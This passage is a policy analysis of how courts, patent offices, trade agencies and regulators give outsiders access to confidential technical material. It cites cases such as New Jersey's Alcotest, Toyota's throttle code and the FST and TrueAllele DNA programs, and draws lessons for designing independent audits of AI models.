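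There is also a good reason for reluctance. *Court-Appointed Experts*, published by Carolina Academic Press, recounts that the drafters acknowledged a court's expert might "acquire an aura of infallibility". A jury can see that a party pays its own expert, but a neutral's mistakes are harder to spot, and much harder if nobody else may read the same material. Masters have nonetheless handled technical secrets. In New Jersey's examination of the Alcotest, a police breath-testing machine, a special master reported on flaws in the source code.

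### Advocates who may not talk to their clients

In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows the higher civil courts to use a closed material procedure, in which the judge considers evidence that would damage national security if disclosed, without showing it to the other party. A security-cleared barrister called a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests. A minister may not rely on closed material at a hearing unless a special advocate is in place, according to the High Court in *Al-Libi v Home Office* (2026).

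Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, described the procedure in detail in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). At first, the special advocate can talk freely with the excluded party and that party's ordinary lawyers. Once the government serves the closed material, the advocate needs the court's permission to communicate with them about the case. The government sees the proposed message first and can object. The excluded party may still send the advocate whatever it likes. When a case has two special advocates, one may read the closed material while the other keeps talking to the excluded party, though the two cannot discuss the material at that stage.

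The advocate then lists the passages that the excluded party should see. The government responds to each, and the two sides often negotiate a "gist", a summary that conveys the point without the damaging detail. The judge decides any remaining disputes. At the closed hearing, the advocate can call evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The judge normally writes an open judgment for everyone and, where necessary, a closed one for those who saw the secret.

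If the government loses a disclosure dispute, it can still withhold the material, but the court can then make it drop or concede a point. Ouseley learned of no case in which the government had withheld material after losing.

Courts can also create more than two layers of access. In September 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance, considered claims by Apple and several campaign groups about "technical capability notices", which the government can use to require a communications company to maintain certain capabilities. The government did not want to say publicly whether Apple had received one. The tribunal held a public hearing, a private one without the campaign groups, and a closed one without the groups or Apple (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). A lawyer instructed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. The judges wrote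 three judgments and put the substance of their reasoning in the public one. An AI audit could similarly produce separate reports for the public, for the company and its regulator, and for a few people cleared to read about dangerous capabilities.

Ouseley's review defends the procedure mainly by comparing it with what came before. Previously, if the government successfully claimed that disclosing evidence would harm the public interest, neither side could use it. That could hurt claimants as well as ministers. The Campaign Against Arms Trade won in the Court of Appeal, and Ouseley found that its success depended on closed material. Courts presume that officials have acted properly, and the closed material overcame that presumption.

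However, the procedure is slow and expensive, and it needs advocates who are willing to serve. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed defects in the system. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that they complained of inadequate support and of the government's failure to respond to Ouseley's recommendations. The government responded the next month, and McCullough, a special advocate, expressed "profound disappointment" in *Washed-up* (2024) that ministers had rejected some important recommendations. A scheme for AI audits would draw on a similarly small group of qualified people, and could stall if they refused to serve.

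### Filtering by a clean team

The members of a clean team usually work for the side that wants the information, as employees or outside consultants. A filter between them and their colleagues protects the information, so nobody needs to believe that the team is neutral. The filter has to suit the information it protects.

In reverse engineering, a lawyer filters what passes from the team that studies a rival's program to the team that builds the new one. The builders send their questions to the lawyer in writing, and the lawyer passes on an answer only if it describes what the program does. Their company keeps dated records of every exchange because it may have to prove years later that the builders never saw the original program.

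Copying this filter into an AI audit would be a mistake. It blocks the rival's code but not the rival's method, because copyright protects only the code. An AI company would often be more worried about the method.

A merger clean team releases only aggregated figures that a lawyer has checked, which is closer to what an auditor needs. The two companies remain competitors until the deal closes, and they must keep competing if it collapses. The buyer may need to know whether the seller's contracts are profitable, but its sales staff should not learn what each customer pays.

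Averages can still reveal secrets. If a team reports an average discount of 12 percent across ten customers, and a week later reports an average of 11.5 percent for nine of them, a reader can calculate that the tenth customer gets 16.5 percent (10 × 12 − 9 × 11.5). Neither report reveals this alone, so the lawyer has to set a minimum group size and check each new report against all the earlier ones.

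Aggregation can also remove details that matter for safety work. A clean team could report that a model's safeguards failed in 4 of 200 attacks without describing any of the attacks. Readers would not know whether the model had produced rude jokes or instructions for making a weapon unless the team also reported how serious the failures were.

### What a reader without an opponent can miss

The danger Wilkey described is real even when an advocate is present. In 2022, the British government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X, a man the BBC said was an informant for MI5, the domestic security service. A senior MI5 officer testified that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's status to the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone. When special advocates asked about this, MI5 stood by the evidence and added detail.

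The Attorney General later admitted that the evidence was false, according to the High Court's *Attorney General v BBC and Beth v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025). In June 2020, MI5's head of communications had told De Simone several times that X was an informant. The court found out only because De Simone produced notes and recordings in late 2024, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025). By then, MI5 had relied on the same evidence in two further proceedings.

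The special advocates asked a good question but got a false answer. Someone on the excluded side who had kept records corrected it. An advocate or auditor who knows only what the holder has supplied may never get that kind of help.

Later events in the case also show how a persistent reader can press for more evidence. MI5 gave the court accounts of two investigations into what had gone wrong. At the special advocates' request, Mr Justice Chamberlain sought the secret version of the external review, and later ordered MI5 to hand over its internal investigation report, policy documents and interview notes, according to the BBC's *MI5 neo-Nazi spy*. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reports that the judges who later considered the matter had the impression that the truth had been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5".

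An AI auditor should be able to demand the original logs and notes, since a company's summary of its own tests may be wrong. Outsiders should also be able to send the auditor evidence throughout the audit, even if the auditor cannot reply. A researcher who has seen a public model behave strangely may know which internal test to ask about. These measures would not catch every lie, but lying would be riskier for a company that did not know what the auditor had already heard.

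### Reading 300 documents out of 10,000

A neutral person who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a company lists 10,000 documents it has withheld from outsiders. An auditor reads 300 of them, picked at random, and finds that the company had a good reason to withhold every one. What does that show about the other 9,700?

If the company had wrongly withheld 1 percent of the list, or 100 documents, each draw would have about a 99 percent chance of landing on a properly withheld document. The chance of this happening 300 times in a row is 0.99 to the 300th power, or a little under 5 percent. The auditor can therefore put the 95 percent upper bound on wrongly withheld documents at about 1 percent of the list, or roughly 100 documents. A quick way to get this percentage is to divide 3 by the sample size.

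The bound means that if 100 or more documents had been wrongly withheld, a sample of 300 with none would turn up less than one time in twenty. The true number could still be zero, and the bound does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that it is below 100. If the auditor had found one wrongly withheld document among the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6 percent, or roughly 160 documents.

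The percentage hardly depends on the size of the collection, so sampling is very useful for large volumes. A clean sample of 300 from a million documents gives almost the same 1 percent bound, although 1 percent of a million is 10,000 documents.

Sampling is much worse at finding a rare but important document. If the list of 10,000 contains a single report of a dangerous test result, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. To rule out ten or more wrongly withheld documents with 95 percent confidence, the auditor would need to read about 2,600 and find none wrongly withheld. To rule out even one, the auditor would need to read 9,500. An auditor should therefore read the obviously important documents in full and sample the rest.

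The calculation also assumes that the auditor judges every document correctly. If the auditor identifies only half of the wrongly withheld documents, perhaps because the company's explanations sound convincing, the bound doubles to about 2 percent. The auditor must also make the random selection, and the company must not be able to change the list or the documents after learning which ones the auditor picked.

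Above all, the calculation assumes that the company listed everything. If it had 12,000 documents and left 2,000 off, the auditor could not have selected those 2,000, and the bound does not cover them. The auditor needs a separate check that starts from another record. For example, the auditor could pick 60 test runs at random from the company's computer logs and look for the matching reports on the list. If all 60 are there, the auditor can use the same arithmetic to bound the share of logged runs with no report on the list at about 5 percent, provided nobody has edited the logs.

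## How do patent offices, trade agencies and regulators handle company secrets?

Courts see company secrets only when someone sues, but government agencies receive them daily and have had to write standing rules for who may read them. Some agencies read the secrets themselves and announce only a decision, while others share them with a competitor's lawyers or a university researcher.

### Applications that stay secret for a while, or for decades

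The US Patent and Trademark Office normally keeps a patent application confidential for 18 months after the earliest filing date and then publishes it. Until then, the office's examiners are almost the only outsiders who read it. During their employment and for a year afterwards, US law bars the office's staff from applying for patents or acquiring an interest in one except by inheritance. This ban is broader than the prosecution bars in court orders because it covers every technology. An equivalent for AI auditors would stop them from owning shares in any AI developer.

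Some applications stay secret for much longer. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens every new application for subject matter that may affect national security, as Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains, and refers the sensitive ones to defence agencies. Each official who reads one signs a dated acknowledgement for the file. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. According to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*, the order blocks publication and the grant of a patent for a year, and the office can renew it a year at a time.

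The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported from patent office data that 5,784 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2017. The office had imposed 132 that year and rescinded 28. Of the new orders, 39 were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion and a less formal source, gives the latest total as 6,543 and the number of John Doe orders in fiscal 2025 as 18. That total would mean a net rise of roughly 100 a year since 2018, close to the pace in 2017, so it is at least plausible.

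Unlike a protective order, a secrecy order silences the owner of the secret. The government could want the same power over an AI audit that found, for example, that a model could help design a weapon. The patent record gives reason for caution about such a power. Agencies renew most secrecy orders year after year, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing them.

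Secrets also come up after the office grants a patent, when a competitor asks the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office, to cancel it. The evidence may include unpublished sales figures or laboratory notebooks. Under the regulation 37 CFR 42.54, a party can ask the board to seal such material and issue a protective order for good cause. The regulation's wording closely follows the federal court rule. The office publishes a default order so the parties don't have to negotiate one.

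Unlike the courts, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board ordinarily makes confidential material public 45 days after it rejects the petition or gives its final judgment, unless the owner asks the board to remove the material from the record. Owners do ask, but they have a harder time if the board relied on the material in its decision. Redactions in an AI audit report could expire in the same way, with the company having to justify each passage it wanted to keep secret after a set date.

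### A frozen microbe and a copy of the weights

A patent application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. If the invention uses a bacterium found in a soil sample, a written description may not be enough, so the inventor deposits a living sample with a culture collection. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 lets one deposit at a recognised collection serve for patent applications in all member countries. The collection tests that the organism is alive and stores it for at least 30 years. It must not reveal that the deposit exists to anyone who isn't entitled to a sample.

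In Europe, once the patent office has published an application, anyone can request a sample of the deposited organism if they promise to use it only for experiments and not to pass it on. An applicant who finds that too risky can choose the "expert solution", under which the collection releases samples only to an independent expert nominated by the requester until the office grants the patent. The expert can study the organism and tell the requester about it, but cannot hand it over. If the application fails, the restriction lasts for 20 years from the filing date.

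This is close to escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and releases it only on agreed conditions. An AI company could deposit a checkpoint of each major model with a neutral custodian on the day of release. The custodian would check that the checkpoint loads and runs, much as a culture collection checks that a microbe is alive. If someone later questioned the model's safety, an expert could examine the deposited copy, and the company could not substitute a safer version or claim to have deleted the original.

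But the microbe's owner has agreed to eventual disclosure in exchange for a patent, and once the patent is granted can sue anyone who uses the organism commercially without permission. An AI company that deposits its weights gets no such exclusive right. The European expert also takes the sample back to their own laboratory, which an AI company would be very reluctant to let an auditor do with its weights.

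Storage is a practical difficulty too. A vial in a freezer costs little to keep and can be tested in an ordinary laboratory, whereas a frontier model needs many expensive, specialised computers to run. A custodian would have to buy or rent those computers, or store the weights encrypted and send the auditor to the developer's machines. The second option is cheaper, but it gives the developer back some control over the test.

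### A protective order that needs no judge

The US trade agencies have the most developed system for showing one company's secrets to another company's representatives. When an American steelmaker complains that foreign rivals are selling at unfairly low prices or receiving subsidies, the Commerce Department investigates the pricing or the subsidies, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether the imports have injured the US industry. Both agencies collect data on prices, costs and profits from competing companies, and each side's lawyers need the other side's figures to argue the case.

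A court can refuse to order disclosure, but the ITC has little choice. According to USITC's *An Introduction to Administrative Protective Order Practice in Import Injury Investigations* (2022), the law requires it to make the confidential business information it gathers available to qualified representatives under an administrative protective order. The US Department of Commerce's *Administrative Protective Order Handbook* (2011) traces that department's parallel system to the same section of the Tariff Act of 1930. A typical ITC investigation goes as follows:

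1. The Commission's Secretary signs a standard order at the start. Nobody negotiates its terms, and the Commission rejects an application if the applicant has altered the form.
2. A lawyer for, say, a foreign pipe maker applies within seven days of the official notice of the investigation. The lawyer swears to being eligible, agrees to obey the order and acknowledges the penalties. Each colleague who wants access has to apply separately.
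3. The Secretary usually replies within three business days and puts successful applicants on a list.
4. Every party must then send the confidential version of its filings to the lead representative for each of the others. The Commission adds its own confidential reports, and answers to its questionnaires from companies that are not parties at all.
5. Anyone who files a confidential document puts brackets around the secrets. They have one business day to correct the brackets and file a public version, and until then readers may not disclose anything in the document to people outside the order.
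6. Within 60 days of the end of the investigation, the representatives return or destroy what they received and certify that they have done so. An appeal suspends this deadline.

A lawyer who applies promptly can get the full complaint, including its secrets, about a week later. The imaginary software expert's 48 pages took 31 days to reach the lawyers who had hired the expert. Trade lawyers get access sooner mostly because the form is fixed, which leaves them nothing to argue about beforehand. The ITC also sensibly adopted the one-day rule because people working against a deadline tend to leave secrets in the public version by mistake.

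The eligibility rules use the test from the U.S. Steel case, so nobody involved in competitive decision-making for a party can apply. In-house lawyers must describe their jobs, list their financial holdings in the company they represent and say whether they help to set its prices. Lawyers must normally belong to an American bar because, according to the USITC handbook, the Commission wants to give access only to people on whom it can impose effective sanctions. It can ban an offender and the offender's partners and employer from its proceedings for up to seven years, and it can refer the matter to a prosecutor or a professional ethics panel. Most breaches end with a warning letter or a private reprimand, but even the possibility of a ban is serious for a lawyer who handles only trade cases.

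AI auditors have no equivalent licence, so an agency that wanted to copy the system would first have to create one, probably by accrediting auditors and reserving the right to revoke their accreditation.

The comparison has a more serious limit. The law exempts information from disclosure if there is a "clear and compelling need" to protect it, and legislators gave the example of a trade secret such as an unpatented formula or process. The ITC rarely grants this exemption, because secret formulas seldom matter in trade cases. Its long experience of sharing secrets is therefore mostly with prices, costs and profits, which go out of date. That experience would be a good guide to sharing incident reports, safety spending or the amount of computing power a company used, but less so for model weights, which look much more like the exempt formula.

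The Commission also generally treats combined figures as confidential if they cover fewer than three companies, if one company accounts for more than 75 percent of the total, or if two together account for more than 90 percent. Suppose three AI developers reported 60, 35 and 5 safety incidents. If the Commission published the total of 100, the second company could subtract its own 35 and learn that the first had at most 65. Under the rule, the Commission would withhold the total because the two largest make up 95 percent of it. An AI regulator that followed this rule might often have to withhold industry totals because there are so few frontier developers.

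### Secrets that stop at the regulator

A drug company often buys a pill's active ingredient from a supplier that will not reveal its manufacturing process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs to know the process, because impurities depend on it. The supplier therefore sends the details directly to the FDA in a drug master file and gives the drug company a letter that lets the agency consult the file when it reviews the pill.

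The FDA does not approve the supplier's file on its own, but reviews it when a drug application refers to it. If the agency finds a problem, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the drug company only that the file has deficiencies. The drug company can therefore learn whether it may sell the drug without seeing the supplier's recipe. A firm that builds medical software on another company's AI model similarly has to answer for a component it cannot inspect. A regulator could review the model developer's safety file once and use it for every product built on that model.

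The arrangement leaks little because so few people see the file. For the same reason, everyone else has to trust the FDA's reviewers, who face no opposing expert. The agency partly makes up for this by inspecting factories, where it can compare the file with what workers do.

Gambling regulators need to be able to check that slot machines on a casino floor still run the approved software. The manufacturer gives a testing laboratory the machine, its source code and the tools to build the program from that code. The laboratory builds the program itself and confirms that it matches the one in the machine. Britain's Huawei centre attempted the same step for telecoms equipment. The laboratory then tests the random number generator and the expected payout, and computes a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the program. The certificate lists the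 approved version and its hash, so an inspector can check a machine against it years later.

AI audits need a similar check, because an auditor may test one version of a model while the public uses another. A hash of the weights would show whether both versions had the same weights, but it would not detect changes to the instructions and filters around the model. Judging whether the model behaves as it should is harder, and a hash would not help with that. A laboratory can calculate what a slot machine should pay out over a million games, but nobody has a comparable formula for how an AI model should behave.

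In many places, the regulator leaves this testing to approved private laboratories, which the manufacturer pays. The risk of losing that approval gives the laboratories a reason not to favor the manufacturer, since they cannot sell these tests without it.

### A data room in Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to share secrets when it accuses a company of breaking competition law, because the company has a right to see the evidence, much of which may come from its rivals. In a confidentiality ring, the companies concerned agree that a short list of people, usually outside lawyers and economists, may receive the confidential documents, but the accused company's own managers may not.

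A data room is stricter, and the Commission uses it mostly for large sets of figures. The company's outside advisers work under supervision on computers with no external connection. They can run their own calculations, for example to test whether the Commission's estimate of a price rise holds under different assumptions. They write their report in the room, and officials check it for secrets before a non-confidential version leaves.

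This arrangement restricts the expert's work less than the American source code room does and relies more on checking the output. That suits an AI audit, where the inspector needs to run experiments as well as read. It also matters who checks the output. In Brussels, an official with no commercial interest in the data does this, whereas in an American software case the holder's lawyers do. The Commission is hardly neutral, however, about a report that attacks its own case.

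### Researchers who can demand a platform's data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to company data even if they have no stake in a case. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) gives qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data on those services. Article 40(4) also lets "vetted researchers" request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or children.

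The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the conditions researchers must meet to be vetted. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, request only the data they need and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, but the regulator in the platform's home country decides, normally within 80 working days. For 15 of the 25 services covered at the time, that was Ireland's media regulator, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

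If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get it. The researchers may receive a copy, or they may have to work in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. The platform can ask for changes or propose mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision. Commercial secrecy can justify tighter security, but it is not automatically a reason to refuse. Platforms may not restrict the researchers' analysis software unless the regulator's terms allow it. This rule would have helped Zeidman, whose comparison tool a judge barred from an offline computer.

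As designed, the scheme solves several problems that trouble inspectors in American lawsuits, but it has been very slow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed procedure, took effect on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

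Regulators seem to have approved no applications for access under Article 40(4) by September, according to notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Twelve days earlier, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) had said that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to investigate Google's AI-written search summaries. AlgorithmWatch itself described making a request in the first week of the scheme, which may be all that Vermeulen and Lemoine meant.

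In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how Ireland's regulator refused their team's request for TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer, had asked for posts, reports from users and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened and were turned down in February 2026 on five of seven conditions. One of the five was proof that they were eligible researchers. They worked full time at two universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

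Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They treated the form like a grant application, but it was a legal filing that a platform could challenge in court, and it needed work from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance, partly to test the system. This is only one case from the first wave, and later applicants should do better. But two of the three had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure, so a less experienced team would probably have struggled too.

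Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these remain superficial. The law also doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to narrow the word to predefined, anonymised sets of numbers. That definition would exclude an internal memo about a failed safeguard.

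On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, vetted researchers should be able to request OpenAI's internal data on systemic risks. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT this covers because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, many conversations never involve a web search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

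A request for data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources would fit the scheme well, but a request for its weights would probably fail the necessity test. The duty to publish results is also hard to reconcile with research into dangerous capabilities. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that the most sensitive work may need new forms of peer review and publication.

### The trading firms that said no

Regulators do not always get the access they propose. In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees markets in futures and similar contracts, published draft rules for automated trading called Regulation AT. The rules would have required trading firms to store the source code of their algorithms and produce it on request, on the same terms as ordinary business records, so that the agency could work out what had gone wrong after a market disruption.

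The firms objected that the code was their most valuable asset and that the agency could demand it without a subpoena. With a subpoena, a firm can ask a judge to narrow the demand or attach conditions before it hands anything over. The firms also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Earlier that year, officials had admitted that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. J. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the agency's commissioners, sided with the firms on source code.

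In 2016 the agency offered a compromise under which it would obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a demand approved by a vote of the commissioners. Critics replied that a special call still gave the firm no chance to go to a judge beforehand. In 2020 the agency withdrew the whole proposal and adopted broader principles for exchanges, with no special right to source code. Firms had also disliked other parts of Regulation AT, including its registration requirements, so the dispute over code may not have been the only reason it failed. The agency can still subpoena an algorithm, as it could before 2015.

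## What has inspection under secrecy found?

Outsiders who read secret software under restrictive terms have found that a breath tester could overstate a driver's alcohol level and that a DNA program silently discarded evidence. Inspectors have also cleared products or disagreed with one another. Six well-documented examples from the United States and Britain show how much the terms of access matter, but not how often secret software is faulty, because most began with someone who already suspected the product and was willing to challenge it.

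### A breath tester with too little memory

In *State v. Chun*, twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the results of the Alcotest breath tester. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired appeals judge as special master. Draeger, the manufacturer, refused to disclose its source code, even under the protective order the special master proposed. He therefore had to rely on "black box" testing, which checks a machine's results on samples of known alcohol content without examining how it produces them. After four months of hearings, he found the machine generally reliable, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008).

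Draeger then joined the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court reopened the question. Its order in *State v. Chun* (2007) called for an independent software firm to examine the code at the defendants' expense and report within 90 days. The two sides could not agree on a firm, and the special master felt poorly equipped to pick one, so the court let each side hire its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and the special master heard ten more days of testimony.

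Draeger's own expert found the most serious fault. The Alcotest measures each breath with both infrared light and a fuel cell, so two breaths produce four readings. If the readings differ too much, the machine requires a third breath, which makes six readings, but the programmer had set aside memory for only four. The machine could then lose the second breath's fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest of the six, it reported the next lowest instead.

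The court estimated that as many as 5 percent of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. Fewer would have received a wrong result, because the result was wrong only if the lost reading was also the lowest. A steady sample of known strength would rarely trigger a third reading, which probably explains why the earlier testing missed the fault.

The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors, but the court regarded nearly all of them as matters of style or theory. It let prosecutors keep using the Alcotest, provided the state recalculated every three-breath result and had the fault corrected. The state also had to restore a disabled feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. In 2013, defence lawyers claimed that the state had not revised the software as ordered, but the court again upheld the test, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High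 Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

### Two readings of Toyota's throttle code

After drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers went through more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation, according to official remarks on the site Lexus Enthusiast (2011). A NASA engineer told the US Department of Transportation that they found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how NASA reached this conclusion.

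People suing Toyota obtained a second review through the courts. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the judge in the federal cases generally barred current employees of rival carmakers from seeing Toyota's secrets but allowed former employees to see them. A plaintiffs' lawyer had told the judge that most available experts had worked for other companies. AI audits would need a similar exception to the California form's ban on past employees of competitors.

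Toyota agreed to show its code in 2011, under security terms that the court sealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011). In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the software engineer Michael Barr describes leading a team of seven that read the code in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. Toyota had claimed that the software used only 41 percent of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Barr put the figure at about 94 percent, according to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*. A stack overflow can corrupt other data, and the software did not always keep a second copy of important values.

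Barr testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma trial in October 2013 over a fatal crash six years earlier. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, according to Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' software experts. The jury found against Toyota, which settled before jurors could consider punitive damages. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that Toyota could not explain skid marks showing the driver had braked.

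Nobody had shown exactly what the software did in that car, but the experts gave jurors reason to think it could have failed, and the skid marks made Toyota's account harder to believe. A federal judge in the Central District of California was stricter in *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), a case about another Camry crash. The judge excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" that experts could have tested but had not. An AI auditor who finds a weak safeguard should try to trigger the failure before blaming the safeguard for an incident.

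### A hidden function in a DNA program

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. FST calculates how much more probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. The office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 and successfully opposed defence requests for the source code, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

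The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the disclosure of a DNA analysis program's source code under a protective order in *United States v. Johnson*. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, then found a function that left a tested DNA location out of the calculation, without telling the user, if certain frequencies at that location added up to more than 0.97.

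The function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and published papers, according to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. Several validation studies had failed to reveal it, though someone may have added it after one of them. A New Jersey appeals court later concluded that the function made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

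The protective order gave Adams access but kept the details from other people whose cases had relied on FST. Caproni lifted the order in late 2017 at ProPublica's request, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. ProPublica published the code, and the public could read two experts' statements without redactions. By then, more than a year had passed since the order for access, and the laboratory had phased FST out. An AI audit agreement would need a rule for telling affected people about a finding while the underlying material stays secret.

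### What the maker of TrueAllele offered

TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics, does a similar job to FST and has about 170,000 lines of code. Prosecutors in New Jersey relied on it against Corey Pickett, whom they accused of a fatal shooting. His lawyers asked for the code and hired Adams to review it. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) sets out the terms each side proposed.

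| Issue | Cybergenetics' offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A company representative watches, and cameras record everything | No comparable surveillance |
| Tools | An offline computer; the expert may not run the code | An offline computer with whatever software the review needs |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and the expert must surrender them (a condition the company later dropped) | Typed notes, code excerpts and screenshots |
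| Breach | An automatic $1 million fine, and the expert accepts all liability | Civil and criminal sanctions |
| Excluded experts | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | Developers of competing software, and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in it |

Adams doubted that any expert would accept the liability clause. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that a person would need about eight and a half years to read the code at ten lines an hour. He used the estimate to argue against disclosure, but it better supports letting experts search and run the program.

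The trial judge refused the defence access to the code. The Appellate Division reversed that decision and held that Pickett was entitled to the code under an appropriate protective order. The court required defendants to show a specific need first, and it wanted the order to have "teeth", such as professional discipline and criminal contempt, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*. The ruling also covered records of the code's design, testing, bugs and changes. Barr's *Firmware Forensics* similarly advises experts to ask for a company's list of known faults, which may be more useful than the code.

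The court ruled on access and did not find a fault in TrueAllele. A month later, The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that reviewers who had started with pen and paper had won a copy they could run and test.

FST supports the court's argument from past cases well, but STRmix, a rival DNA program, does not. Early in the opinion, the court wrote that analysts discovered STRmix's errors after its developer had to reveal the code. It later accepted that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) also objected that some briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its program.

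### Protective order or privilege?

A trade-secret privilege goes further than a protective order because it lets the owner refuse to show the secret at all. New Jersey recognises such a privilege unless it would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal courts should not recognise one. In her view, the privilege lacks the history that courts assume it has, harms defendants and protects secrets more than trade-secret law does. She also considers it unnecessary because a protective order can protect the owner. Civil courts already use such orders between direct competitors, and criminal defendants rarely compete with companies that sell DNA software.

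Samuelson (2017) points out in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* that judges could correct the mistake themselves, because in most states the privilege comes from their own decisions. Many have sided with the vendor instead. The California Court of Appeal (2015) set aside an order to disclose TrueAllele's code in a murder case. The New Jersey judges counted eighteen courts that had rejected independent review of the program, but thought those rulings relied too heavily on one another and on Perlin's evidence. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and had advised on the seventh.

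Cybergenetics (2022) replies that source code is "entirely irrelevant" to scientific testing, and offers defence experts free use of the program for testing. Perlin adds in Forensic Magazine's *Bill Questions Proprietary Algorithms Used in Probabilistic Genotyping Software* that pirates can easily copy source code. Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Software by Legal Teams* describes a procedure for experts to request the code. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about the terms of that procedure.

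The reply about testing is partly right, as the STRmix errors show, but testing works best when the tester knows the right answer. Nobody can independently calculate the correct figure for a complicated DNA mixture, so a plausible wrong figure may go unnoticed. FST's validation studies also did not expose its hidden function. The risk of piracy justifies strict control of access, which a protective order provides, but not a right to refuse access altogether.

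### Two months with California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, could demand voting-machine code without a lawsuit because the state decided which machines its counties could use. Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released* describes a two-month project by 42 researchers. Some read source code and documents, and others formed red teams that tried to break into the machines.

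The researchers examined systems from Diebold, Hart and Sequoia that the state had already approved, and the red teams compromised all three. According to Rubin's *California source code study results* (2007), the Diebold code reviewers found "serious design flaws" that attackers could exploit to affect election outcomes, and the Hart reviewers warned that many attacks would be extremely hard to detect. The red teams deliberately ignored any safeguards that counties might have added (*Overview of Red Team Reports*), so their success did not prove that an attack would work in a real election.

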